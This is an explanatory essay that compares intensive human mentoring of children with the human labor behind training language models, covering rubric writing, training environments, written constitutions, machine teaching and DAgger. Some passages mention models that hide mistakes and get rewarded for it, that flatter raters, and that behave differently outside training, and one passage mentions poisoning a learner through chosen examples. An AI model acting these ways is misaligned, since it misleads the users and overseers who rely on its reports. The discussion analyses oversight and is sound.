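Kosse and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of mentoring's effect on the children came from contact with a more prosocial adult and 20 percent from more time in activities such as conversation and board games, leaving 40 percent unexplained. This split depends on statistical assumptions, because nobody randomly assigned children to kinder or less kind mentors. It also depends on how one measures kindness. In the 2017 version of the paper, the mentors scored 0.34 SD above the mothers in the target group. In the 2018 version, which also counted altruistic activities in daily life, the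 gap was more than 1 SD. The mentors had volunteered for a charity, so counting such activities probably favored them.

Two other results support the idea that the mentor's character mattered. Children gained most when their mothers scored low on prosociality. The 2017 figures imply an effect of about 0.50 SD for a child whose mother was one standard deviation below average, and 0.12 SD for a child whose mother was one standard deviation above. The mentoring also did not change the children's patience or willingness to take risks, two traits on which mentors and mothers hardly differed. If children pick up from a mentor the traits that other adults around them lack, the choice of mentor may matter as much as the hours. A developer could draw the same lesson about choosing people to train a model, but it may not carry over, because children imitate adults they are attached to and it is not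 clear that a model has anything that functions like attachment.

The mentoring affected schooling as well as generosity. Falk, Kosse and Pinger (2025), in *Mentoring and Schooling Decisions*, found that children with a randomly assigned mentor were 20 percent more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school. This leaves open whether the mentors changed the children's values specifically or made the children more confident and secure, which in turn made them kinder.

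### Five years of directed friendship

An older and much longer program gives a reason for caution. Richard Cabot, a physician and professor of social ethics at Harvard, started the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to prevent delinquency by giving boys a steady adult friend. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes its history. Cabot's staff paired boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class districts of two Massachusetts cities, matching them on 142 ratings of their health, temperament and families. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counselor. Wartime shortages later cut the study to 506 boys.

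The program called the counselors' approach "directed friendship". They took the boys on trips, helped them with reading and arithmetic, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. They visited each boy about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, or roughly 130 visits, nearly six times the number of meetings in the German program.

Researchers judged the results mainly from official records, which leave out undetected crimes, minor misconduct and ordinary kindness. By 1948, 96 of the boys with counselors had appeared in court, compared with 92 of the others. By 1956, 107 of the boys with counselors had been convicted of a serious crime, compared with 95 of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the program seemed to have had no effect.

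Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, traced the men into middle age and published the results in 1978. The men who had counselors had done no better on any outcome and worse on several. They were more likely to have symptoms of alcoholism, signs of mental illness, heart trouble or high blood pressure, and more of them had died before 35. Among the men with a criminal record, those from the program were more likely to have committed at least two crimes. Yet about two thirds of the men from the program told McCord that it had helped them, so relying on participants' opinions would have made the program look like a success.

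McCord suggested several ways the help could have harmed the boys. They might have come to depend on it. They might have absorbed their counselors' middle-class values and then come into conflict with their families and neighborhoods. Or the counselors might have raised hopes that went unmet in adulthood. McCord found some support for this last explanation.

She later came to favor a different explanation, which *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) recounts. Boys at the program's summer camps may have bragged to each other about delinquent behavior and encouraged it. If so, the harm came from the time the boys spent with each other, not from their time with an adult. The records fit this explanation, since much of the harm appeared among boys who had been to camp. But the counselors chose who went, and may have sent boys who were already heading for trouble. Nobody can say which of the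 comparison boys they would have sent.

McCord's *Cures That Harm* (2003) also reported that the damage grew with the length and intensity of the treatment. However, the amount of treatment was not randomly assigned, and counselors had an obvious reason to spend more time on boys who were getting worse. Most comparisons of hours in tutoring and autism therapy also lack random assignment.

We can't be very sure that the program did harm. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane point out that McCord's follow-up kept men whose matched partners were missing, which gave up part of the protection that matching provides, though she did analyze the results by pairs in a 1981 paper. The comparison of repeat offenders also covered only men who had committed at least one crime, according to Northeastern University's *Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study* page. If the counselors had kept some boys who would have offended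 only once from offending at all, those boys would have dropped out of the comparison, and the remaining offenders from the program would have looked worse even though nobody had been harmed.

The boys with counselors also started at a slight disadvantage. According to Welsh and colleagues, Gottfredson noticed that the comparison boys were better off on 19 of 20 measured traits, though the differences were small. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 38 percent of the boys in the program had no father at home at the start, compared with about 32 percent of the others.

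That 2019 paper followed the men into old age. Among 235 complete pairs, 220 men in the program group and 210 in the comparison group had died, a difference that chance could explain. Welsh and colleagues conclude that the harm to survival seen in middle age did not last. Too few men died young to tell whether that harm was ever real. Before age 40, 15 men died in the program group and 13 in the comparison group. With counts that small, the program could have either halved or doubled the risk of early death.

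The evidence that the program failed to prevent crime is much stronger than the evidence that it caused any. That failure alone is sobering, since the program lasted longer than almost anything a school could offer and was staffed by paid professionals. But it does not contradict the German trial, because a boy can become slightly more generous and still commit crimes. The German researchers found small differences in generosity and trust up to two years later, while the American researchers counted convictions over decades. The German children may also fare no better than their peers at 45, but it is too early to check.

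### After the attention ends

Researchers looked for differences in values four decades after one program, the Abecedarian Project. It began in North Carolina in 1972 and randomly assigned 111 infants from poor families to full-time educational child care until age five or to a comparison group. The care was intensive but not one-on-one, with roughly three infants per adult at first and six children per adult later.

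When the participants were in their early forties, researchers invited them back to play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018), in *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, found that those who had attended the program were more willing to refuse unequal offers, even ones that favored them. *Mental Health and Social Development Effects of the Abecedarian Approach* adds that they also insisted on equal shares more than a sample of young adults from the general population did.

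Participants gave up money when they refused these offers, so the result is better evidence that they care about fairness than any questionnaire would be. But it comes from a game played by fewer than 111 people, and researchers have tested the Abecedarian participants on many outcomes, some of which would differ between the groups by chance. The program's graduates also had no fewer arrests as young adults than the comparison group. The program may have changed only their preference for equal splits, which is one part of good character.

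Most interventions never get a follow-up this long, and shorter follow-ups often find that the gains have shrunk. Researchers call this fadeout. It has long been known in reading and mathematics, but many people hoped that social and emotional skills would last longer, because a child who learns to control his temper gets on better with others, who then treat him better. *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* tested this hope with 86 randomized trials of educational programs for children from infancy through adolescence. It found no sign that social and emotional gains lasted longer than academic ones.

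Some gains last. In 2017 Rebecca Taylor and colleagues pooled follow-ups of 82 school programs in social and emotional learning and found that positive social behavior was still 0.13 SD higher at least six months later. The German mentors did well by comparison. Their effect was still 0.22 SD after two years, about four fifths of its original size, although both estimates are imprecise enough that the true share could be much lower.

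Fadeout can happen because the treated children slip back or because the others catch up. Catching up is a natural explanation for a skill such as reading, which every child is learning anyway. It works less well for values, because when a child stops spending an afternoon a week with a generous student, the other influences in his life pull him back to where he was. A model would not forget a lesson just because the intensive oversight ended, but later training could overwrite it.

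### Reasons and rewards

Psychologists say a child has internalized an adult's value when he comes to act on it as his own. Martin Hoffman, who studied internalization for decades, divided parents' discipline into force and threats, withdrawal of affection, and what he called induction, in which the parent explains how the child's behavior affects someone else. For example, a parent might say "If you push him, he'll fall and cry," or tell a child why a friend is upset and how to make it up to her.

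In a 1967 study, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein asked seventh graders how their parents disciplined them. Their measures of the children's values included how much guilt characters felt in stories the children completed, and which classmates the children named as considerate. In middle-class families, children whose mothers often used induction scored higher, and those whose mothers relied on force scored lower. In working-class families there was hardly any pattern. The study also doesn't show which came first. Parents may give a considerate child more reasons because reasons are enough to stop him.

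Hoffman thought that induction works by directing the child's attention to the victim, so that the child feels sympathy and then guilt. The parent has to apply some pressure or the child will not listen, but too much makes the child think about the parent's anger instead of the person he hurt. Hoffman argued that over time the child remembers the reason but forgets who gave it, and so comes to regard the value as his own.

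A small experiment by Jonathan Freedman in 1965 supports the point about pressure. He told boys not to play with an attractive toy robot, giving some a mild warning and others a severe threat. Nearly all the boys in both groups obeyed when left alone with it. Several weeks later, a different adult let them play with whatever they liked, and more than twice as many of the severely threatened boys chose the robot. As for reasons, Ross Parke found in 1969 that children who had heard an explanation for leaving certain toys alone touched them less when the adult went away, though he measured this over minutes rather than years.

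Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that no method of discipline is best in general. A child has to both understand correctly what the parent wants and accept it. Clear and consistent messages help with understanding. Acceptance depends on whether the child thinks the parent's response fits the offense, whether he wants to please the parent, and how far the value feels like his own idea. Explanations can fail at either point, for example when they are too abstract for a toddler or when a teenager has heard them many times.

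This account suggests that an adult who gives a child much more attention has time to find out whether the child has understood. But the adult's constant presence also risks making it obvious to the child that the value came from someone else. AI developers who train models on the reasons behind rules are relying on something like Hoffman's argument. Whether a model can make a value its own in his sense is a separate question.

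Rewards may work against internalization. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some preschoolers a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which all of them already enjoyed. A week or two later, when the pens were out again with no reward on offer, those children spent about half as much time drawing as children who had been promised nothing. Children who had received the certificate as a surprise drew as much as before. Similarly, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2008 that twenty-month-olds who got a toy each time they helped an adult later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing.

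In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments on how rewards affect motivation. Most measured how much people kept doing an activity once the rewards had stopped and they were free to choose, which is close to how one would want to measure values. Rewards for taking part reduced this free-choice activity by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28. Praise raised it by 0.33, though less reliably in children. Deci and his colleagues suggest that people who feel controlled by a reward stop seeing the activity as their own choice, while people who are praised learn that they are good at it.

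Judy Cameron and David Pierce, who had published their own analysis in 1994, thought the danger was exaggerated. In 2001 they and Katherine Banko pooled 145 studies and found no harm from rewards overall. Rewards increased people's later interest in dull tasks. They reduced interest in tasks people already enjoyed when the reward was tangible, promised in advance, and only loosely tied to how well people did.

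The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that paying people to do what they already like can make them like it less, and Deci's group never expected rewards to reduce interest where there was none. They still disagree about rewards for good performance, where the answer depends on how one sorts the studies. For values, much depends on where the child starts. Prizes could weaken a toddler's existing desire to help, but a child who never shares may need some reason to begin, and the rewards in intensive autism programs are mostly for things the child was not doing at all. The experiments also used activities such as drawing and puzzles, which are very different from honesty, and few lasted more than a few weeks.

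### What twin studies can say about upbringing

For most personality traits, children who grow up in the same home are hardly more alike than their genes alone would make them. If personal attention shapes values, we would expect them to resemble each other more.

Twin studies compare identical twins, who have essentially the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.50 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.25, which is roughly typical for adult personality. Under the usual assumptions, the share of the differences between people that comes from growing up in the same family is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one, which here is zero. Genes account for half of the differences, and the other half comes from measurement error and whatever makes two children in one home turn out differently.

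Adoption studies support the same conclusion. Unrelated adults who grew up in the same family are barely more alike in personality than strangers, and identical twins raised apart are nearly as alike as those raised together.

The family seems to matter more for some values than for personality. In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult twins how religious they were and how religious they had been as children. The shared home explained more than half of the differences in childhood religiousness but less than a fifth in adulthood. This looks like fadeout on a larger scale, with children following their parents while they live with them and then making their own choices. For antisocial behavior, a 2002 review by Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman estimated that the shared home explained 16 percent of the differences.

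A program could still do more, because twin studies only explain the differences among the families in the sample. Nearly all parents teach their children not to steal, so that teaching explains little of why children differ, however important it is. Something that almost no family does can't explain much either. If an unusual upbringing made children a standard deviation kinder but reached only one child in a thousand, it would account for about 0.1 percent of the differences in kindness.

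The real effect of the German program illustrates the same point. Even if half of all children had been offered mentors, a gain of 0.27 SD would account for only about 2 percent of the variation among them. And if only one twin in each pair had a mentor, the standard method would group the gain with measurement error rather than with the effects of the shared home.

Upbringing can matter a great deal when it is far outside the usual range, at least for the worse. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues followed children whom British families had adopted from Romanian orphanages in the early 1990s. Those who had spent more than six months in the orphanages were still more likely as young adults to have trouble with attention and social boundaries, despite many years in caring homes. No study has found a benefit of that size from giving a child with an ordinary home much more attention than usual.

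## How much human labor goes into shaping a model today?

Whether a model gets too little human attention depends on how that attention is measured. A "human-to-model ratio" could mean the number of people per model, the human hours per unit of training, or the share of training episodes that a person judges. Thousands of people can work on a single model, far more than will ever teach one child, and still judge only a tiny part of what it does in training.

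### Three ratios for one model

In tutoring, the number of people is a good guide to attention because tutor and pupil spend the same time on the work, but a model can make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to read a dozen. Human hours per unit of training are a better measure, though the figure depends on the unit. *ToolAnchor* (2026) describes a small training run, on a cluster of eight chips, that taught a model to use software tools. Its settings allow for 3,000 rounds, each with 32 tasks and 16 attempts at each task, or about 1.5 million attempts in total. If people had spent five minutes judging each attempt, they would have needed 128,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 64 people. That is 128,000 hours per model, about 43 hours per weight update, or five minutes per attempt.

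The share of episodes that a person judges, or coverage, is a simple fraction:

coverage = (human hours × judgments per hour) ÷ episodes

Suppose 1,000 people work 2,000 hours each and make 12 judgments an hour. Their 24 million judgments would cover 24 percent of a run with 100 million episodes, but only 0.24 percent of a run with 10 billion. If each episode takes an hour to check, the same people could judge 2 percent of the smaller run and 0.02 percent of the larger one.

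Low coverage is a bigger problem for correcting bad behavior than for noticing it. If a model hides a mistake in one of every million episodes, people who judge 24 million randomly chosen episodes will see this about 24 times, whether the run has 100 million episodes or 10 billion. But in the larger run, the model will also hide a mistake in nearly 10,000 episodes that no person judges, and the automatic part of the training may reward it.

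### From ranking answers to writing tests

In 2022, people training models still spent much of their time judging answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of the roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors. They supplied example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, or between 130,000 and 300,000 answers in total. The model then practiced on 31,000 prompts with no human ratings. Most of the ranked answers came from an earlier version of the model that had not yet done any of this practice.

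Little of this labor concerned values. Only about 1 percent of the ranked prompts asked for a moral judgment, and during training the contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. But OpenAI chose the contractors with some care, partly for how well they agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive.

The work has changed since then, partly because ratings are a crude signal. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 feature from The Verge about the companies that sell training data, explains that a model can learn to please raters by telling users they have made an excellent point. AI companies now pay lawyers, doctors, consultants and programmers to write rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain. In one of OpenAI's medical tests, an answer to a question about an unresponsive neighbor earns points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a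 defibrillator and perform CPR, and the rubric has 16 other criteria.

Writing a good rubric is slow. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Surge AI, which sells this kind of work. An expert writes a task and a model answer. The rubric's author reads several AI responses, restates what the user wants and why, and then writes 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviews the result, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

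The author also has to check that an AI judge will apply each criterion as intended. This means grading an answer by hand and comparing that grade with the judge's, then editing the answer so that the correct grade changes and checking that the judge's grade changes too. One criterion told the model to avoid alliteration in a poem, and the judge marked the words "his heart" as a violation, so the author had to explain what poets mean by alliteration.

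After that, software does the marking. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), for example, a model attempted each task eight times, and a second model, GPT-5.4 Mini, checked every attempt against every criterion. A person who writes rubrics is therefore closer to someone who sets an exam and its marking scheme than to a tutor. The rubric writer may look at a few answers beforehand, but does not see or respond to the mistakes this particular model makes during training.

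The total hours are still large. *Feeding the machine* reports that people often spend ten hours or more on a single rubric, and that AI companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. These figures come from people in the data industry, who may want it to sound big. If they are roughly right, 100,000 rubrics at ten hours each would take a million hours. A child who had 40 hours a week of Lovaas's treatment for two years got about 4,000 hours, so the model would get about 250 times as much.

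A million hours is a small amount of time per episode, though not a negligible one. For an early 2026 post by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks. Several wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. If a model attempts each task 64 times, ten hours of writing per task comes to about nine minutes of human time per episode, even though no person judges the episodes. The figure falls if the model returns to the same task later, or if the developer reuses the rubric for its next model.

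People also build training environments, which are simulated software where a model can practice. For example, a model might search a copy of a vacation rental site for the cheapest two-bedroom listing on certain dates, and a program would check its answer. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

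Some training tasks need almost no new labor. Kourabi and Patel describe software that searches public code collections for bugs that programmers have already fixed, then uses the programmers' tests to grade a model's attempt at the same fix. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks drawn from one such collection to train its V3.2 model. Many of the programmers probably didn't know their work would be used for training. Nobody has a comparable collection of honest and dishonest acts with tests for grading a model's behavior.

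Kourabi and Patel note that contractors still grade some model outputs and give feedback on the errors. The companies in *Feeding the machine* say that AI developers still buy the older kinds of data along with the new ones.

### People and money in 2026

Suppliers of training data often quote the size of their networks. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says that Mercor, the company he runs, has a network of more than five million experts. A magazine feature reposted by beSpacific gives a more useful figure, also from Mercor. Around 30,000 professionals work on the company's platform each week, less than 1 percent of the network. Surge has more than a million gig workers, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, but it is unclear how many are working at any one time.

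Mercor also has some of the best-documented revenue, because reporters have seen its accounts. The Information found that it took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from the makers of AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Revenue was growing quickly and had passed an annual rate of $2 billion by June, according to Foody, quoted in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

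These figures allow a rough estimate of the hours worked. 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same accounts, reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $410 million for the half year. Contrary Research found that Surge, a competitor, advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists. If Mercor's contractors averaged $50 to $100 an hour, they worked about four to eight million hours in six months. For 30,000 people, that is five to ten hours a week each, which is believable for part-time work.

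If those contractors had only judged episodes, at 12 episodes an hour, they could have covered roughly half to all of a run with 100 million episodes. But they work for several AI companies on many models, and much of what they produce is rubrics and tasks. Language models may also have done some of the work. One researcher told Barber and Denain how hard it is to make sure that contractors aren't using them.

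There are no good statistics for the whole industry. *Feeding the machine* gives the most quoted figure, a rough estimate by investors and industry insiders that AI companies spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025. About five companies accounted for most of that spending. In *The Data Factory*, a 2025 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, the head of Labelbox said every leading Western AI company spent over $1 billion a year. Labelbox sells training data and sponsored the episode.

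The 2026 estimates of spending on data that Contrary Research collected vary too widely to be much help. A conventional market report gives $2.6 billion, which is almost certainly too low, since Mercor and Handshake alone were together taking in $3 billion a year. Contrary Research's own estimate is $35 billion to $70 billion. It assumes that half of the big technology companies' capital spending is for computing, and that they spend a further 10 to 20 percent of that half on data. The 10 to 20 percent figure came from the head of another company that sells data. The latest revenues that Contrary Research gives for six large suppliers add up to about $5.9 billion a year, but some of those figures are as old as 2024, and the sum leaves out the AI companies' own staff. A total of $10 billion or more for 2026 therefore seems reasonable, though nobody has measured it.

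Whether spending on human labor is large compared with spending on computing depends on what is counted. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that data-labeling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's leading models. But their computing cost covers only each model's final training run, not experiments and failed attempts, and their revenue figures can include work for customers who weren't building language models.

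Counting computing more broadly gives the opposite result. Epoch AI estimated, based on reporting by The Information, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. That September, the company was reportedly discussing spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. That is about a quarter of the 2025 training figure, and environments include software as well as labor. Barber and Denain expected OpenAI to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

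None of these estimates separates work on values from work on skills, and most of the money seems to go to skills. *Feeding the machine* lists software engineering as the field in most demand, followed by finance and consulting, because the work is valuable and success is fairly easy to check. The claim that models get very little human time is wrong for training as a whole, but it could still be right for values. An AI company could try labor-heavy shaping without a new industry. One percent of $10 billion would pay for a million hours at $100 each, if the company could find people who were good at this kind of teaching.

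### One document, millions of outputs

To shape a model's values, AI companies rely heavily on a much smaller group of people, who write a document describing how the model should behave. A model then helps turn that document into training data. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to write conversations where the document might be relevant, write responses that fit its values, and rank possible responses. The company can train later versions of Claude on this data.

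Few people write these documents compared with the number of contractors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Claude's constitution lists fifteen outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Anthropic also asked earlier versions of Claude for comments. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that dozens of people have contributed text directly to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, and that many more have commented. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change.

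Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, and hopes that the reasons in it will guide Claude in new cases. OpenAI's document is primarily for people, so that employees and the public can see what the company intends and argue about it. OpenAI also trains and tests its models against the document.

This approach is attractive because it takes little human time per response. If 50 people spend 200 hours each on a document, and a model uses it to write or rank ten million responses, their 10,000 hours come to less than four seconds per response. People who judged the same responses at 12 an hour would need more than 800,000 hours. These figures don't show whether the method that uses less labor teaches values as well.

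Mistakes multiply in the same way. A tired rater who misjudges an answer gets one label wrong, and other raters may outvote it. But a model may misread an ambiguous sentence in a constitution every time it applies, much as the AI judge did with alliteration. Someone has to check a sample of the results to catch such errors, so the method still needs some direct human judging.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's public models do not yet fully reflect the document, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training can lag behind changes to the document or accidentally teach the wrong thing. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. And people use models in so many ways that no training process could include them all.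 This last problem would remain even if people judged every training episode.

### What one hour reaches

A tutor teaches one child or a few at a time, and someone has to repeat the lesson for each new child or group, which is why intensive tutoring in American schools recently cost about $2,000 a pupil. A developer pays to train a model once and then copies the weights. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, according to Contrary Research. If people spent a million hours teaching the model at $100 an hour, it would cost $100 million, or about 12 cents per user. Giving the same number of children an hour each of one-on-one tutoring would take 800 million hours.

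The cost per learner, which limits tutoring almost everywhere, is a much weaker objection to teaching a model one-on-one. Developers have to repeat some of the labor because they release new models often, but they can reuse many of the rubrics, environments and documents.

Copying also makes bad teaching more harmful. When a tutor passes on a bad habit, the pupil has other teachers, and the tutor's other pupils may not pick it up. A bad habit trained into a model's weights is in every copy from the first day, and it affects users who never meet the people who taught the model.

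## What can a teacher do for a learner trained by gradient descent?

How much an hour of human work helps a model depends on which cases the person chooses and where in the model's work they step in. Researchers have studied both choices mathematically. Machine teaching is the study of the best lessons for a learner whose learning rule the teacher knows. Ordinary machine learning uses a set of examples to find a good model, but in machine teaching, as Zhu, Singla and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018), the teacher already knows the right model and looks for the set of examples that leads the learner to it and is smallest or takes the least effort to teach.

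Choosing examples can be useful even when the teacher already knows the right model, because the teacher may have no way to program it into the learner. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can sort rocks correctly but cannot put that ability straight into a student's mind, and so has to choose rocks to show. People who want a model to be honest are in a similar position.

The choice of examples can matter far more than their number. Suppose employees may accept gifts up to some limit between $0 and $1,000, and a learner has to find that limit to within about a dollar. If the learner sees gifts of random value, each marked acceptable or not, it needs about 1,000. If it can choose which gifts to ask about, it can halve the range with each question and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the limit is $50 needs only two examples, an acceptable gift just under $50 and an unacceptable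 one just over it. Zhu and colleagues give the same three numbers for finding a cutoff on a line.

Two examples are enough only because the learner already assumes that there is a single limit and that nothing else matters. A learner that also considered who gave the gift, or why, could find many other rules that fit both examples.

The teacher also has to know how the learner learns, because a good lesson for a model may look nothing like a good lesson for a child. Many training methods include a pull toward small weights, which keeps a model from fitting a few examples too closely. Suppose the right rule is that the output is twice the input, and the pull is strong enough that a learner shown an input of 1 and the correct output of 2 settles on a multiplier of 1. If the teacher shows it an output of 4 instead, it will settle on 2, so the false example teaches the right rule. If the teacher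 doesn't know how strong the pull is, no finite set of examples will teach the rule exactly, though the teacher can estimate the strength by asking the learner questions.

### Teaching a single weight

Large models learn in many small steps, so a teacher can watch the learner and pick each example to suit its current state. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, worked out how much this helps. The idea is easiest to see in a learner with one weight, *w*, which predicts an output by multiplying the input *x* by *w*. The right value of the weight is *w\**, so the correct output is *y* = *xw\**. With a step size of η, gradient descent on the squared error changes the weight like this:

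new *w* = *w* − η*x*(*xw* − *y*)

Subtracting *w\** from both sides gives the effect on the error, which is the distance between *w* and *w\**:

new error = (1 − η*x*²) × old error

Suppose *w\** is 2, the weight starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The example *x* = 1, *y* = 2 moves the weight to 0.2, which removes a tenth of the error. If the teacher keeps showing that example, the error takes 44 steps to fall to 1 percent of its starting size. But a teacher who picks *x*² = 10 (an input of about 3.16 and an output of about 6.32) moves the weight to exactly 2 in one step. Larger inputs overshoot:

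| *x*² | Error after one step, as a share of the original | Size of the error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | −100% | 100% |
| 25 | −150% | about 5,800% |

The best example depends on the learner's step size as well as the target. If the teacher thinks the step size is 0.1 but it is 0.3, the example that would be ideal at 0.1 doubles the error every time.

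For learners with many weights, Liu and colleagues split the effect of an example into two parts. The difficulty of an example is the squared length of the slope it produces, and its usefulness is how well that slope lines up with the direction the weights need to move. Then:

new distance² = old distance² + η² × difficulty − 2η × usefulness

In the one-weight case, the example with *x* = 1 has a difficulty of 4 and a usefulness of 4, so the squared distance falls from 4 to 4 + 0.04 − 0.8 = 3.24, which is 1.8 squared. The example with *x*² = 10 has a difficulty of 400 and a usefulness of 40, so the squared distance falls to 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. The formula usually favors easy examples early in training, because hard ones make the weights jump too far, and it favors harder examples later. When Liu and colleagues had a program teach a learner to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the program chose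 clear digits first and more awkward digits later.

They proved two main results. Under a condition that squared error satisfies, a teacher who follows the formula is never slower than one who picks examples at random. If the teacher can also make up new examples, the number needed to get within a small distance of the target grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so each tenfold improvement takes the same number of extra examples. With random, noisy examples, a tenfold improvement typically takes about ten times as many examples in total.

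These results apply to a linear learner, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and a convex measure of error, which has no local minimum higher than its lowest point. The teacher has to know the target weights, the learner's current weights and the step size. The follow-up paper *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) describes this teacher as one that "knows almost everything about the learner". A language model is not linear, and its error is not convex. Its developers do know its current weights and step size, which is more than any tutor knows about a pupil. But nobody knows the target weights, which here are the billions of weights that an honest model would have, and anyone who did could install them without teaching.

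Liu and colleagues also tried teachers with less information. One had access to the learner's outputs but not its weights, and another built its own imitation of the learner from its answers. Both usually sped up learning compared with random examples, and on the handwritten digits the imitating teacher did almost as well as the one with full information. Similarly, human tutors became more effective when researchers told them which ideas their pupils had not yet mastered. So even incomplete knowledge of the learner helps, at least if the teacher is right about the target.

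A skilled teacher who is wrong about the target will teach the wrong value just as fast. Suppose the right weight is 2 but the teacher believes it is 3. The same input of 3.16, now paired with an output of 9.49, moves the weight to 3 in one step. An unskilled teacher with the same belief who always shows *x* = 1 moves the weight only to 0.3 in the first step and takes 44 steps to get close to 3, which leaves time for somebody to notice the error. Zhu and colleagues treat sabotage as an ordinary case of machine teaching. An attacker who wants a spam filter to let certain messages through can choose emails that shift the filter's cutoff, using the same mathematics as a well-meaning teacher. More skilled teaching, or more hours of it, brings a model closer to the teacher's target, whether or not that target is good.

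### Correcting the learner's own attempts

Demonstrations show what an expert does only in the situations the expert gets into. A learner that makes a mistake may end up in a situation the expert never met, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first imitates the expert's demonstrations. Then it tries the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it got into. The learner trains on all the examples collected so far, tries again, and gets new corrections.

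In one of their tests, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and a program learned to steer from the images on the screen. With plain imitation, more demonstration laps did not help, because the person's laps were all much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of correction. In another test, a program learned to play Super Mario Bros. from an expert player, also a program. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so an imitator that ended up against one often stayed stuck there. Learners that got stuck during training and were shown what the expert would do there learned to get free. By analogy, a person who only demonstrates honesty never shows a model how to admit to a lie it has already told.

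Both methods have a theoretical limit on how much mistakes can add up. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance of a mistake at each step. With plain imitation, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. With DAgger, it exceeds the expert's by at most about *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterward. With 100 steps, a 1 percent error rate and *u* = 1, the limits are 100 extra mistakes for plain imitation and 1 for DAgger.

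Those are upper bounds, and the one for plain imitation is loose here. Even a learner that got every step wrong after its first mistake would make about 37 mistakes in 100 steps on average. Also, ε for plain imitation is the error rate in situations the expert gets into, while ε for DAgger is the error rate in situations the learner gets into, which may be harder.

DAgger's advantage depends on the learner being able to recover from its mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is 100 mistakes again. The expert also has to know the right action in every situation the learner reaches. The proof also assumes a well-behaved measure of error, which neural networks generally don't have, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*.

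A later paper, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), studied imitation using the same measure of error as language-model pretraining. It showed that if the learner can match the expert exactly and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, mistakes grow only linearly with *T*. Without further assumptions, no method that asks the expert for corrections can improve on that. This weakens the usual argument for correcting a model's own attempts, because plain imitation isn't always as bad as the *T*² limit suggests.

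Corrections can still help in at least two cases that matter for models. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that errors do compound when the learner cannot fully match the expert, and that no efficient change to the training method removes the problem entirely. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that corrections beat demonstrations when mistakes are easy to recover from and the cost of teaching depends on how many situations the expert judges, not how many complete demonstrations they give. A developer who pays people by the hour is closer to paying per situation, since a person can judge one doubtful moment without performing the whole task.

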